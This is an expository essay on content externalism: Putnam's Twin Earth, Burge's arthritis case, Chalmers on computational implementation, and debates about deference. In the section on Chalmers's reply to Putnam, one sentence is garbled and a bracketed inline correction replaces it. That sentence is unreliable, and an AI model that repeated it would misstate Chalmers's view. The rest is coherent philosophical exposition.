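# Content externalism and computation: whether a program can fix what a mind's thoughts are about

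## Intentional states, computation and the claim that computation is enough

Content externalism is the view that what a person's thoughts are about depends partly on things outside that person, such as the substances they have dealt with or the people whose language they speak. Hegel and Wittgenstein held versions of it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, but the arguments that philosophers still discuss date mostly from the 1970s and after. Many people in cognitive science and artificial intelligence think that running the right computation is enough for having a mind. If they and the externalists are both right, a machine could run the same computation as you and have a mind, but believe different things from you.

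### What a belief is about

An intentional state is a mental state that is about something. It need not involve intending to do anything, and regrets and memories are intentional states too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* uses the example of someone who believes that water is liquid at room temperature. A belief's content is how it represents things as being, and this one represents water as liquid when it is at that temperature. In English, a "that" clause usually gives the content. Someone who hopes that water is a liquid at room temperature has a different kind of state with the same content.

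Content matters because a belief's truth depends on it. The belief that water is liquid at room temperature is true if water is liquid at that temperature and false if it isn't. Desires also have contents, but instead of being true or false, they are satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it.

The extension of the word "water" is everything the word applies to, including every puddle and glassful of water. Reference is the relation between the word and the substance it picks out. Concepts have extensions and reference too. Two thoughts can refer to the same thing and still differ in content, at least on the usual way of counting contents. The Morning Star and the Evening Star are both Venus, but a person who doesn't know this can believe that the Morning Star rises in the east without believing that the Evening Star does.

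### Supervenience, and the two sides of the dispute

Philosophers state the disagreement about content in terms of supervenience. A-properties supervene on B-properties when no two things can differ in their A-properties without also differing in their B-properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, so this arrangement supervenes on the painting's microphysical make-up. Who painted it and what it would sell for at auction do not supervene on that make-up.

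Because of the "can" in the definition, a supervenience claim rules out even a possible pair of things that match in B and differ in A. One coherent description of such a pair is therefore enough to refute the claim, which is why the debate relies so heavily on thought experiments.

Internalists about content claim that what a thinker's states are about supervenes on what is inside the thinker. Externalists deny this for at least some contents. They hold that two people could match molecule for molecule and yet believe different things, and Hilary Putnam tried to describe two such people in his Twin Earth thought experiment. Content is narrow if internal duplicates must share it, and broad if it can differ between them.

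Externalism claims more than that surroundings cause beliefs, which everyone accepts. Radiation can cause cancer, but having cancer is still an internal condition, and an internalist can say the same about belief. Externalists think belief is more like a mosquito bite, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*. A mark on the skin is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it, so an exactly similar mark made by a surgeon would not be one. Everyone also agrees that knowledge depends on the world, since nobody can know that it is raining when it isn't. The dispute is about states such as belief and desire, which a person can have even if the belief is false or the desire unfulfilled. In a 2009 PhilPapers poll, 51.1% of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned toward externalism, 20% endorsed internalism, and the rest gave some other answer.

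Supervenience is only a pattern of covariation, and Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, stresses that such a pattern leaves open what produces it. Showing that content fails to supervene on the brain would refute internalism, but it would not explain how anything outside the brain gives a thought its content.

### What it is to run a computation

A computation, as mathematicians study it, is an abstract object: a set of states, with rules for moving from one to another. A brain or a laptop is a physical thing. Implementation is the relation between the two when the physical thing runs the computation. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a paper he wrote in 1993, proposed that a system implements a computation when the causal structure of the system mirrors the formal structure of the computation. To check this, sort the system's physical states into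 groups and pair each group with one formal state. Then go through the rules. Wherever the computation has a rule leading from state S to state S′, being in a physical state from S's group must reliably cause the system to move into one from the group for S′. (For a machine with inputs and outputs, each rule starts from a state together with an input, and leads to a new state together with an output.)

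A two-state machine is enough to show why the word "reliably" is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* uses a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, with its output fed back as its next input. If it starts at 0, it runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. An electronic circuit could implement it, with a low voltage for 0 and a high one for 1.

As a rock warms in the morning sun, its temperature goes from T to T+1, then T+2, then T+3. We can count T and T+2 as 0, and T+1 and T+3 as 1. The rock then also goes through 0, 1, 0, 1. If matching the sequence were enough to run a computation, the rock would be running the same one as the circuit.

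The mapping captures only what the rock happened to do that morning. If the rock had been at temperature T in the evening, it would probably have cooled and never reached T+1. The sun warmed the rock, and nothing about being at T makes a rock go on to T+1. In the circuit, a low voltage leads to a high one at any hour, however the voltage came to be low. So the rules must hold counterfactually, meaning they must be true of what the system would do if it were in a given state, as well as of what it did.

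Much depends on this requirement. In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, which is any machine with a finite list of states and rules like those above. Between 12:00 and 12:07, for example, a rock's total physical state is never exactly the same twice, because outside influences keep disturbing it. If *a* stands for all the total states the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and *b* for those in the second, fourth and sixth, then the rock goes through *abababa*, just as a two-state machine would. A similar relabelling works for any other automaton without inputs. If Putnam is right, and if some computation is enough for having a mind, then rocks have minds.

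Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, found two gaps in Putnam's argument. First, the rock's moves from *a* to *b* are not reliable, since slightly different weather at 12:03 could have put it in a state with no label. Second, an automaton may have a rule for state C even if a particular run never reaches C, and Putnam's labels don't define what C would be in the rock, let alone what the rock would do in that state.

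Chalmers could not simply call both objections convincing, however, because he went on to show that a modest repair avoids them.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should read: "Chalmers did not leave it there, because a modest repair gets round both objections."]

Suppose the system contains a clock, a part that goes reliably from one reading to the next regardless of outside conditions. If odd readings count as 0 and even readings as 1, the two-state machine's rules also hold counterfactually. If the system also contains a dial, a part that stays at whatever setting it is given, the unused settings can represent states that the actual run never reaches. Chalmers proved that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no inputs.

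Chalmers took this to show that such automata are unsuited to describing minds, because their states have no inner structure. In his preferred formalism, the combinatorial-state automaton, each overall state is a list of values, one for each separate part of the physical system. The rules fix how each part's next value depends on the values of all the parts and on the input. A machine with 1,000 parts and ten possible values for each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and the system must make the right transition from every one of them. There is no reason to think a rock meets that standard. He accepts that a rock still implements some very simple computations, as everything does on this account.

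A combinatorial-state automaton describes a system's causal organization, which is the pattern of causal interaction among its parts, whatever they are made of. Replacing a neuron with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs leaves that organization unchanged. The definition does not specify what any state represents. Chalmers left meaning out on purpose because he wanted computation to be a foundation for the study of mind and thought the notion of content was too poorly understood to build on. Defenders of the rival semantic account count only the processing of representations as computation.

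### Whether running it is enough

Chalmers's thesis of computational sufficiency is that the right kind of computational structure suffices for having a mind and a wide variety of mental properties. This means there is at least one computation such that anything implementing it has a mind. He argues that mental properties depend on causal organization, which a computation can specify in as much detail as one likes. Digestion is different, because a computer could implement whatever computation a stomach implements without breaking down any food.

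The thesis of computational explanation is the weaker claim that computation provides a general framework for explaining cognitive processes and behaviour. Someone could agree that the best account of how people plan a route is computational and still deny that a machine running the same computation would be thinking about where to go. Whether such a machine would be conscious is a separate question.

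Computation could be enough for having a mind without being enough for having a particular belief, and Chalmers exempts mental properties that depend partly on the environment from his claim that computation is enough. If A supervenes on B and B supervenes on C, then A supervenes on C. So if a thinker's beliefs supervened on the computation the thinker implements, and that computation supervened on the thinker's inner physical state, then the beliefs would supervene on that inner state. Externalists deny this conclusion, so they have to reject one of the two suppositions. The first is the obvious candidate, though some externalists reject the second and hold that a system's surroundings help determine what it computes.

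Even if internalism were true, it would not follow that computation fixes belief. An exact physical duplicate of you has your neurons as well as your computation, and an internalist could think the neurons matter to what you believe.

Jerry Fodor (1980), in *Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology*, argued that computational processes respond only to the formal properties of symbols, roughly their shape or syntax, and not to whether the symbols are true or what they refer to. He called this the formality condition and conceded that he could not define "formal" precisely, beyond saying that formal properties are not semantic.

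Methodological solipsism is the accompanying research policy of explaining behaviour by how people represent the world to themselves, setting aside whether the representations are true or what they are connected to. Fodor's example, in the text that Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*, is Terry Winograd's program for arranging blocks and answering questions about them. The blocks did not exist, but the programmer had set up the machine's memory as it would have been if they had, and the computation ran just the same.

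Fodor still held that thoughts are about things. When he thought that the pitcher Robin Roberts won 28 games, he took himself to be thinking about Roberts, whereas a machine that printed the same sentence would not refer to anyone just by doing so. He supposed the difference lay in how he and Roberts were causally situated in the world, and he doubted psychologists would ever have a workable science of that relation.

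## Twin Earth: how surroundings change what a word and a belief are about

Hilary Putnam set out the Twin Earth story in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), an essay about the meanings of words. It describes two people who are the same on the inside but whose word "water" applies to different liquids. Some years later, Tyler Burge claimed that their beliefs differ too, which Putnam had not done. Most of what the story implies about minds depends on Burge's claim.

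### The two assumptions

"Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension, assuming every animal with one organ has the other. They differ in meaning, so meaning must include more than extension. Philosophers called this additional part the intension, and usually thought of it as a concept that a speaker grasps. Nearly everyone assumed that two terms with the same intension must have the same extension, though Putnam remarked that nobody had ever offered an argument for this.

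He traced the traditional theory of meaning to two assumptions:

1. To know what a term means is simply to be in a particular psychological state.
2. The meaning of a term, in the sense of its intension, determines its extension.

The psychological states in question are narrow, meaning they do not presuppose that anything exists besides the person who has them. Being jealous of your neighbour is not narrow, because it requires that your neighbour exist. Putnam called the restriction to narrow states methodological solipsism, a name Fodor later used for his research policy.

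Suppose Oscar knows what "water" means. By the first assumption, knowing this means being in a certain narrow state. Knowing that "water" has one intension is a different state from knowing that it has another, so anyone in exactly the same narrow state as Oscar must give the word the same intension. By the second assumption, words with the same intension have the same extension. Two speakers in exactly the same narrow state therefore cannot use a word with different extensions. If even one such pair could, at least one of the assumptions would be false.

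### Oscar in 1750

Twin Earth is a planet almost exactly like ours, down to its English speakers. The liquid in its lakes has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ. In ordinary conditions nobody could tell XYZ from water. It tastes the same, quenches thirst and falls as rain, and people on Twin Earth call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word meant the same on both planets. After analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

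In 1750, no chemist on either planet could have made that analysis. Putnam imagined a typical English speaker of the time, Oscar₁, and his counterpart on Twin Earth, Oscar₂, with the same feelings and interior monologue. He argued that Oscar₁'s word still applied to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ, just as their descendants' words did in 1950. The two scientific communities would have needed about fifty years to find this out. If the case is as he described it, the Oscars share a narrow state but their words differ in extension, so the two assumptions cannot both be true.

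Someone could object that the extension of "water" was not yet settled in 1750. On this view, it was then a loose word for any clear, drinkable liquid, and chemists later gave it a stricter meaning. Putnam therefore needed to explain how a word could apply to one liquid and not to another before anyone could tell them apart.

### How a sample fixes an extension

Putnam's account starts with pointing. Someone teaches the word by holding up a glass and saying "this liquid is called water". The learner should then apply the word to anything that is the same liquid as the sample, a relation Putnam wrote as "same_L". Two things are same_L if both are liquids and they agree in important physical properties, which normally means what they are made of and how the ingredients fit together. The definition presupposes that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what the speaker's community calls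 "water", so it fails if the glass turns out to hold gin.

Neither the teacher nor the learner has to know which properties the sample has. Two liquids can have the same or different compositions whether or not anyone has checked, and checking may take a lot of research. So an English speaker in 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would have been mistaken, even though nobody at the time could have corrected them. Later chemists could discover the mistake without changing what the word meant.

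Putnam supported this by imagining Archimedes with a piece of metal that passes every ancient test for gold but isn't gold. Suppose Archimedes watches us run further experiments, and the metal separates into two others when it melts, or vaporizes at a different temperature from the rest of what he calls gold. Putnam expected Archimedes to conclude that the piece might not be gold after all. If so, Archimedes was using his tests to find gold, not to define it. Putnam conceded that we can't be certain how ancient Greek words worked, but he thought there could be no serious doubt about present-day English ones.

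The sample also governs talk about how things might have been. A possible world is a complete way that things could have gone, and the rule for "water" could take either of two forms:

- For every world W and everything x in W, x is water if and only if x is same_L as the stuff we point to **in W**.
- For every world W and everything x in W, x is water if and only if x is same_L as the stuff we point to **in the actual world**.

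Take a world with XYZ in its lakes. By the first rule, water is XYZ there. By the second, the lakes contain no water. Putnam chose the second rule, which makes "water" what Saul Kripke called a rigid designator, a term that picks out the same thing in every possible world where it picks out anything. Since water is in fact H₂O, it could not have been anything else, although people had to do chemistry to learn this. (Two-dimensional theories of meaning keep both rules, as two aspects of one word's meaning.)

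Some such words cover substances with different hidden structures. "Jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ chemically but have the same texture. Putnam said that if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. So whether XYZ is a kind of water or only resembles it depends partly on what fills Earth's lakes.

Putnam saw two ways to repair the traditional theory. One was to say that the Oscars give "water" the same meaning and that meaning does not determine extension. The other, which he preferred, was to count the extension as one component of the meaning. That makes the second assumption, that meaning determines extension, trivially true. It also means that knowing a meaning is not a narrow psychological state, which Putnam summed up by saying that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

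### From the word to the belief

Burge, in *Other Bodies* (1982), moved the story to a time when scientists on each planet know the formula of the local liquid, but Adam, on Earth, and his counterpart, Twin Adam, on Twin Earth do not. Each of them says, "There is some water within twenty miles, I hope." Burge used "twater" as an English name for XYZ. Adam hopes that there is some water within twenty miles, and Twin Adam hopes that there is some twater within twenty miles. These "that" clauses give the contents of their hopes, so the contents differ.

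Burge gave two reasons to reject the internalist suggestion that Twin Adam could be hoping for water even though Twin Earth has none. First, Twin Adam has had no contact with water, or with anyone who has, and no word in his language translates as "water", so it would be a mystery how he acquired the concept. Second, if his beliefs were about water, many of his everyday ones would be false, such as the belief that there is water in his glass. Yet he formed his beliefs in the same way as Adam, and they guide his actions just as well, so there seems to be no reason to call Adam's beliefs true and his false.

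Burge's best example uses a general belief about water, not one about a particular glass or stream. Someone tells Adam and Twin Adam, "Water lacks oxygen," and each believes it. Adam's belief is false, but Twin Adam's is true if XYZ contains no oxygen, so it is hard to see how they could believe the same thing.

Putnam himself described the Oscars as exact duplicates in their thoughts, and compared "water" with "I". When both Oscars think "I have a headache", each is thinking about himself, but their concepts of themselves don't differ. Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose extension changes with the context of use. Putnam held that "water" has an unnoticed indexical component, because it applies to whatever is the same liquid as the water *around here*.

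If he was right, the twins could have the same thought and apply it to two liquids. Burge compared this to the case of Alfred, who believes of a certain apple that it is wholesome. If the apple were replaced with one that looks identical but is rotten inside, Alfred's belief would be false, though he would think of the apple in the same way. An internalist can accept all of this.

Burge replied that "water" isn't indexical. Suppose Adam travels to Twin Earth, still speaking English, and says of a stream of XYZ, "Water flows in that stream." If "water" meant "the same liquid as the stuff we call 'water' around here", he would be right, because "here" would now refer to Twin Earth. But on Putnam's own account, he is wrong. Burge allowed that speakers often use an indexical when they introduce a word, as in "*this* is water", but the word need not stay indexical afterwards. The twins' words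 differ as words of two languages can.

Putnam later recalled that in 1975 he knew there must be consequences for the philosophy of mind but was unsure what they were (a Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi problem set reproduces the passage). In his 1980 paper on methodological solipsism, Fodor wrote that people on Twin Earth do think that water is wet, even though their thought is about XYZ. Burge complained that Fodor gave no defence of this claim at all.

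### Whether the twins are duplicates

The human body is mostly water, so if Oscar₁'s cells contain H₂O and Oscar₂'s contain XYZ, the two men are not alike molecule for molecule. An internalist could then attribute the difference in their beliefs to the difference in their bodies.

Burge solved this by changing the example. Any ordinary word for a natural kind will work, such as "aluminum", "elm" or "mackerel", provided that the person has never ingested any of that kind. Suppose the seas of Twin Earth contain a fish that looks just like mackerel but belongs to another species, and that Adam has seen mackerel at the market but never eaten any. Adam and Twin Adam can then match molecule for molecule, even though Adam believes that shrimp are smaller than mackerel and Twin Adam believes this of the other fish. The original example may still be good enough for the question about computation,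 since two brains could have the same causal organization despite a difference in their chemistry.

A different objection is to Putnam's claim that the twins are in the same psychological state. Jacquette (2016), in *Thoughts on Twin Earth*, posed it as a dilemma. If each twin means only the stuff he can recognise by its look, taste and uses, then they mean the same thing, and the meaning is in their heads. But if the liquid actually in the lakes is part of what each twin is thinking, then their thoughts belong to different psychological kinds, and Putnam has not found two people in the same state.

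Miller (2025), in *'Water' and 'Water'*, raised a related doubt about whether the Oscars use the same word. Putnam assumed they do when he asked whether *the* word "water" has the same meaning on both planets. A shared meaning can't make it the same word, since Putnam concluded that the meanings differ. A shared sound can't either, since Oscar still uses the same word when a cold changes his pronunciation. If a word's origin determines which word it is, then the two planets have two words. And if the Oscars know different words, Miller suggested, they may differ psychologically, and that difference could explain the difference in meaning. Miller argued that Twin Earth supports externalism less well than people think, not that externalism is false.

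Both objections damage Putnam's formulation of the argument. But internalism is a claim about people who match on the inside, and an externalist can specify the match without using psychological terms. Burge did this by holding fixed the twins' movements, dispositions and inner functional states, and also their physical make-up in cases like the mackerel one. If all of this matches and their psychological states still differ, internalism is false. McGinn, in *Externalism Re-Formulated*, would hold fixed how things seem to the twins and ask whether that settles what they mean. On his version, it doesn't matter what their brains are made of.

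Jacquette's other suggestion, that the twins mean only what they can recognise, is a more serious objection. If it is right, XYZ is water, the twins' words have the same extension, and Twin Earth provides no counterexample.

### Whether XYZ is water

Segal's view in *Reference, Causal Powers, Externalist Intuitions and Unicorns* also conflicts with Burge's. He accepted that concepts of particular individuals have broad content, but denied that everyday concepts of liquids and animals, such as water and tiger, do. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that, without a doctrine of essences, Putnam's externalism has no account of what makes two samples the same substance that is general enough to support his verdict.

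Putnam allowed that "water" has several senses. Which properties are important depends on people's interests, and someone who uses XYZ as water may reasonably call it water. He denied only that this is the main sense. He argued that if looks and taste were enough to make something a lemon, an object that looked and tasted like one would still be a lemon after an electron microscope showed it was a machine. Burge took it as obvious that XYZ is not water, and added that anyone who disagrees will have to say the same sort of thing about aluminum and helium.

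In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020) recruited 600 people online and gave each a short story about a Twin Earth version of water, gold or tigers. Participants chose whether the liquid, metal or animal was the real thing, was not the real thing, or was the real thing in one sense but ultimately not in another. The researchers analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. When the liquid looked and behaved like water, 54% chose the two-sense answer, 21% said that it was water and 25% said that it was not. Those who said it was not the real thing were also a minority for gold (26%) and tigers (37%).

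The two-sense option is long and allows for both answers, so people might have picked it just to be safe. Results from a comparison group, who read about a liquid that differed from water in appearance as well as in chemistry, make this less likely. Only 15% gave the two-sense answer, and 81% said that the liquid was not water. In a follow-up, 182 people rated their agreement with each half of the statement separately on a seven-point scale. The claim that there is a sense in which the thing belongs to the kind averaged 4.73, and the claim that there is a sense in which it does not averaged 4.39, both a little above the midpoint of 4.

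Context mattered too. Tobia and colleagues told some of another 456 participants about a university rule on supplying materials for science tests, and others about a town rule. In the water version, the town rule restricted home pools, and participants were more willing to call XYZ water under that rule than under the university's. In a more realistic case, involving genetically modified salmon, 150 people online and 193 graduate students at elite universities were more willing to call the fish salmon at a farmers' market than in a laboratory.

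The researchers prefer the explanation that people sort natural kinds by two separate criteria, one superficial and one concerned with deeper causes. They admit that a single sliding scale might explain the answers, in the way that a man of five foot eleven is tall in a sense and not tall in a sense. Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2019), in *Reports from Twin Earth*, present evidence that fits the sliding scale rather well. In their three experiments, people's judgments depended on both appearance and underlying nature, and varied by degrees with how similar a new sample was to familiar ones. They regard this as a problem for traditional theories on both sides.

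The experiments show that philosophers should stop presenting "XYZ is not water" as what everybody would say. They are weaker evidence against externalism itself, which requires only that some contents depend on the surroundings. In the water case, 79% of participants chose an answer that includes a sense in which XYZ is not water. If "water" has such a sense, the twins' words differ in extension when they use it that way, and Burge can apply his argument to the corresponding beliefs. An internalist can point out that the superficial sense is just as real, and that the twins share it. Tobia and colleagues asked participants only how to classify the liquid, not what someone on Twin Earth believes. Philosophers also disagree about how far ordinary speakers' classifications settle what a word refers to.

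Professional philosophers lean toward externalism. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, of whom 1,514 answered the question about mental content. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 58.12% accepted or leaned toward externalism, 26.35% accepted or leaned toward internalism, and 24.24% gave some other answer. The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one view. Counting only those who endorsed a single view gives 53.83% for externalism and 21.93% for internalism. PhilPapers warns against comparing these numbers with those from 2009 because the population was different, so the rise from 51.1% does not show that anyone changed their mind. The question was also about externalism in general, not Twin Earth. Many respondents presumably learned the Twin Earth story as students and were taught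 the expected verdict with it.

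## How a linguistic community helps fix what a speaker believes

In 1750 nobody could have told water from XYZ. With most substances, though, some people can tell the real thing from its lookalikes and others can't, and they all use the same word. Putnam's essay gives two more examples, about speakers who lack this expertise. Burge then described a case in which the physical surroundings stay the same and only other people's use of a word differs.

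### Elms, beeches and the people who can tell them apart

Putnam asks us to suppose that people can make pans out of molybdenum and that only an expert can tell them from aluminum ones. On a new version of Twin Earth, molybdenum is the common metal and people cook with it, but they call molybdenum "aluminum" and aluminum "molybdenum". An Earth speaker and his twin who know no metallurgy may be in the same psychological state when they use the word "aluminum", but the Earth speaker refers to aluminum and his twin refers to molybdenum. A metallurgist from either planet could tell the two metals apart.

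Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of each was the same, roughly that of a common deciduous tree. Yet his word "elm" applied to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. To answer the objection that his two concepts must differ in some hidden way, he imagined an exact twin on a planet where people call beeches "elms" and elms "beeches". The twin has everything in his head that Putnam has, but refers to beeches when he says "elm".

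Putnam explained this by what he called the division of linguistic labour. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few know how to test whether a ring is gold. Everyone who cares about gold needs the word, but most of them needn't learn the test, because they can rely on the people who know it. The community as a whole can therefore recognise gold even though most of its members can't. Putnam hypothesised that every linguistic community has some words like this. He thought that other words, such as "chair", don't depend on experts, and that "water" didn't before chemistry. He compared words that do to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, and thought philosophers had treated words too much like hammers, which one person can use.

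If "elm" applies to whatever is the same kind of tree as the local samples, then botanists discover what the word applies to rather than decide it, and they could be wrong. Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, doubt that a community needs people who can recognise every case, since people could talk about COVID before anyone could do that. The examples of elms and aluminum therefore leave it unclear how much of the difference between the twins is due to other speakers and how much to the trees and metals around them.

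### The patient who feared arthritis in his thigh

Burge's argument in *Individualism and the mental* (1979) has three steps. The first describes an ordinary visit to the doctor. The patient, whom later writers call Alf, is rational, speaks English well, and has had arthritis for years. He correctly believes that he has it in his wrists and ankles and that stiffening joints are a symptom of it. Then he comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that this can't be so, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Alf is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

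In the second step, Burge imagines that Alf has lived the same life, up to the moment he tells the doctor of his fear, in a community that uses "arthritis" more broadly. Doctors, lexicographers and informed laypeople there apply it to various rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge holds fixed Alf's physical history from birth, his diseases, movements, pains and mental images, and the word forms he hears, says aloud and rehearses silently. Alf's dispositions are also the same, and so is whatever sequence of inner states leads from what he takes in to what he does, as long as we describe those states without mentioning what they are about. That would include any computation his brain runs, unless the computation itself depends on his surroundings. The only differences are how other people use the word and whatever follows from that.

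The third step is about what Alf believes in the imagined community. The word "arthritis" applies to other ailments as well there, so it does not mean arthritis, and he has no other word that does. It is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. So he doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, and he probably lacks the other arthritis beliefs too, even the true ones about his wrists. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief, which is true.

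Sawyer (2003) points out in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism* that Burge did not offer this as a deduction. An internalist can describe the imagined case differently without contradiction, but must then reinterpret much of what people ordinarily say about one another's beliefs.

The argument applies even to words that don't name a natural kind with a hidden structure. On the definition Burge used, "arthritis" groups ailments by where in the body they occur, and another community could group them differently. So the argument should work for any word people can use while only partly understanding it, such as "brisket" or "contract".

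McKinsey (1993), in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, thought that this last condition severely limits the argument. He imagined Arthur, a specialist who works out the concept of arthritis on his own, before his language has a word for it. Other people's usage seems irrelevant to Arthur's belief that arthritis is painful. If so, the argument shows at most that a person can have such a belief in two ways, either by understanding the concept fully or by understanding it partly and belonging to a community with a word for it. An internalist could then restrict internalism to beliefs held with full understanding.

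Burge had also reversed the case, with a patient who understands "arthritis" correctly in the actual community and an imagined community where everyone else uses the word more widely. McKinsey replied with a story about a man who is asleep when rheumatologists vote to widen the word's definition. McKinsey thought it absurd to say that the man wakes up without his old concept. That seems right, but the man learned the word from people who used it in the old way, unlike the patient in Burge's imagined community. Arthur is a better example for McKinsey, though few people understand many of their words as well as Arthur understands his.

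### What a speaker has to do to share a word

Alf accepted his doctor's correction at once, and many philosophers think that this kind of deference connects his thoughts to everyone else's. To defer is to use a word with the meaning that other speakers, often experts, give it. Accounts differ on what deference requires.

Some philosophers hold that a community helps fix what a speaker believes only if the speaker is disposed to accept correction. Actual correction can't be necessary, since Burge noted that Alf might have died as soon as he told the doctor of his fear. Alf also has the same disposition in both communities, so it can't by itself explain why his beliefs differ between them. At most, it ties him to whichever people are around him.

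Cappelen and Deutsch argue that Alf doesn't need to defer to experts to have beliefs about arthritis. Someone who accepts correction about arthritis only from a religious guru can still complain about their arthritis, and so can someone who regards medical expertise as a tool of repression and refuses to listen to any doctor. It is also hard to say which experts should count. A leading specialist who speaks only Mandarin doesn't help determine what an English word means, and one who speaks English as a second language might misuse "arthritis" just as Alf does. If the experts are the specialists who use the word correctly, then something other than their opinion must already have made that use correct.

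Appealing to a speaker's intention to use a word as others do would avoid the problem of finding experts. Kripke held that names pass along a chain of speakers, and he thought that each speaker must intend to keep the reference of the person he got the name from. Cappelen and Deutsch object with the example of an anarchist whose neighbour has a noisy baby named Alpha. The anarchist has trained himself never to form such intentions, but he is still talking about the baby when he says "I wish Alpha wouldn't scream so much".

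One could reply that the anarchist's behaviour shows that he defers, whatever he tells himself. Cappelen and Deutsch answer that he could avoid any behaviour the objector names. This is less convincing, because someone who did nothing to keep his use of "Alpha" in line with his neighbour's would probably soon stop talking about the baby. Their claim that the intention isn't enough is more convincing. If Bob uses "dog" to mean cat, Max can't make his own word "dog" mean cat just by intending to follow Bob.

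The least demanding account requires only that a speaker belong to the community. Michael Dummett, whom Lassiter quotes, held that each person's version of a language is a partial and partly incorrect theory of the common language. On this view, a speaker can be wrong about a word whatever his attitude to other speakers. Cappelen and Deutsch deny that Burge required deference at all. But Buckley, in *Social Externalism, Segal and Contradictory Intuitions*, reads Burge as requiring deference to the community, whether or not it contains experts on the word.

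Membership in the linguistic community can't be quite enough. In one of Burge's own examples, someone thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink and asks for some at breakfast. Burge agreed that it would be misleading to say that this person thinks he has been drinking orangutans. So a speaker also needs some minimum competence with the word. Requiring both membership and minimum competence fits the cases better than the stricter accounts do, but it leaves the minimum vague. Cappelen and Deutsch don't expect anyone to find exact conditions, and appeal to the causal connections among past and present speakers. Schroeter and Schroeter (2016), in *Semantic deference versus semantic coordination*, also prefer causal and historical links, but between thoughts. They contrast this with the internalist strategy of building deference into the speaker's own criterion, so that Alf would think of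 arthritis as something like whatever doctors here call "arthritis".

A person can also partly understand a concept when there is nobody to defer to. When Isaac Newton developed the calculus, he had many correct thoughts about the limits of particular series, but his explanations of what a limit is were confused, and nobody else at the time understood it better. Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, uses this and other examples to argue that deference is irrelevant to how people can think with concepts they only partly understand. Judges, for example, seem to have weighed the expected utility of precautions before most of them had encountered any economic theory. If Greenberg is right, something besides other speakers must be able to make up for gaps in a person's understanding.

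### Whether Alf has a concept of his own

An internalist can say that Alf was right about his thigh. On this view, he has his own concept, "tharthritis", which covers ailments of the thigh as well as the joints, and his only false belief is about what the English word means. Wikforss, in *Social Externalism and Non-Empirical Errors*, discusses a reply of this kind by Donald Davidson. Suppose Davidson thinks "arthritis" applies only to inflammation caused by calcium deposits, while a friend knows better, and both say "Carl has arthritis". Davidson held that saying the two believe the same thing would mislead people unless the report also mentioned his odd view about calcium.

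Wikforss is not an externalist, but she thinks this reply has an unacceptable consequence. People often disagree about what causes arthritis or what elm leaves look like. If every such disagreement gave them different concepts, they would be talking about different diseases or trees, and so would not be disagreeing. The reply also fits badly with how Alf behaved at the doctor's, where he was worried about his leg rather than the meaning of a word. If his belief had been true all along, he could have answered that he still had the condition he meant, whatever doctors call it. Instead he dropped the belief and asked what else the trouble might be. He may also have had a false belief about the word, but he could still have had one about his leg.

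Segal (2006) thinks it is a mistake to rely on the intuition that Alf believes he has arthritis in his thigh. In *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions*, he borrows an idea from Brian Loar and imagines that Alf goes to France and learns the word "arthrite" without realising that it translates "arthritis". Alf will say in English that he has arthritis in his thigh and deny it in French. Alf is rational, so Segal concludes that he has two concepts, even though the two words have the same public meaning. Speakers therefore don't automatically think with the public meanings of their words. Segal also argues, less confidently, that Alf means arthritis by "arthrite" and therefore doesn't mean it by "arthritis". If so, there is no good reason to think that his English concept would have been different in the other community.

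Buckley objects that Segal assumes rational people can always tell, by reflecting, whether two of their thoughts have the same content. Many externalists reject this assumption. Burge distinguished the concept a person uses from the explanation they would give of it, and said that people can think with a concept they explain badly. On this view, Alf might have one concept and two explanations of it.

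Even if Alf does have two concepts, both could apply to arthritis and nothing else, just as "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus. Segal's French example is a good argument against the idea that everyone who uses a word attaches the same content to it, but externalism requires only that the concept Alf has in his actual community differ from the one he would have had in the other community.

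### Whether the mistake is about the word or the disease

In her own objection, Wikforss grants that Alf has the ordinary concept of arthritis and is mistaken about his thigh. Burge said that the mistake was conceptual or linguistic, not an ordinary empirical one. Wikforss argues that Burge needs this claim. If "arthritis afflicts only the joints" is an empirical claim, then the imagined community may simply have a different theory of the same disease. Its doctors might have discovered, for example, that the virus inflaming the joints also inflames the ligaments. In that case "arthritis" means the same in both communities, and Alf means the same thing by it in both.

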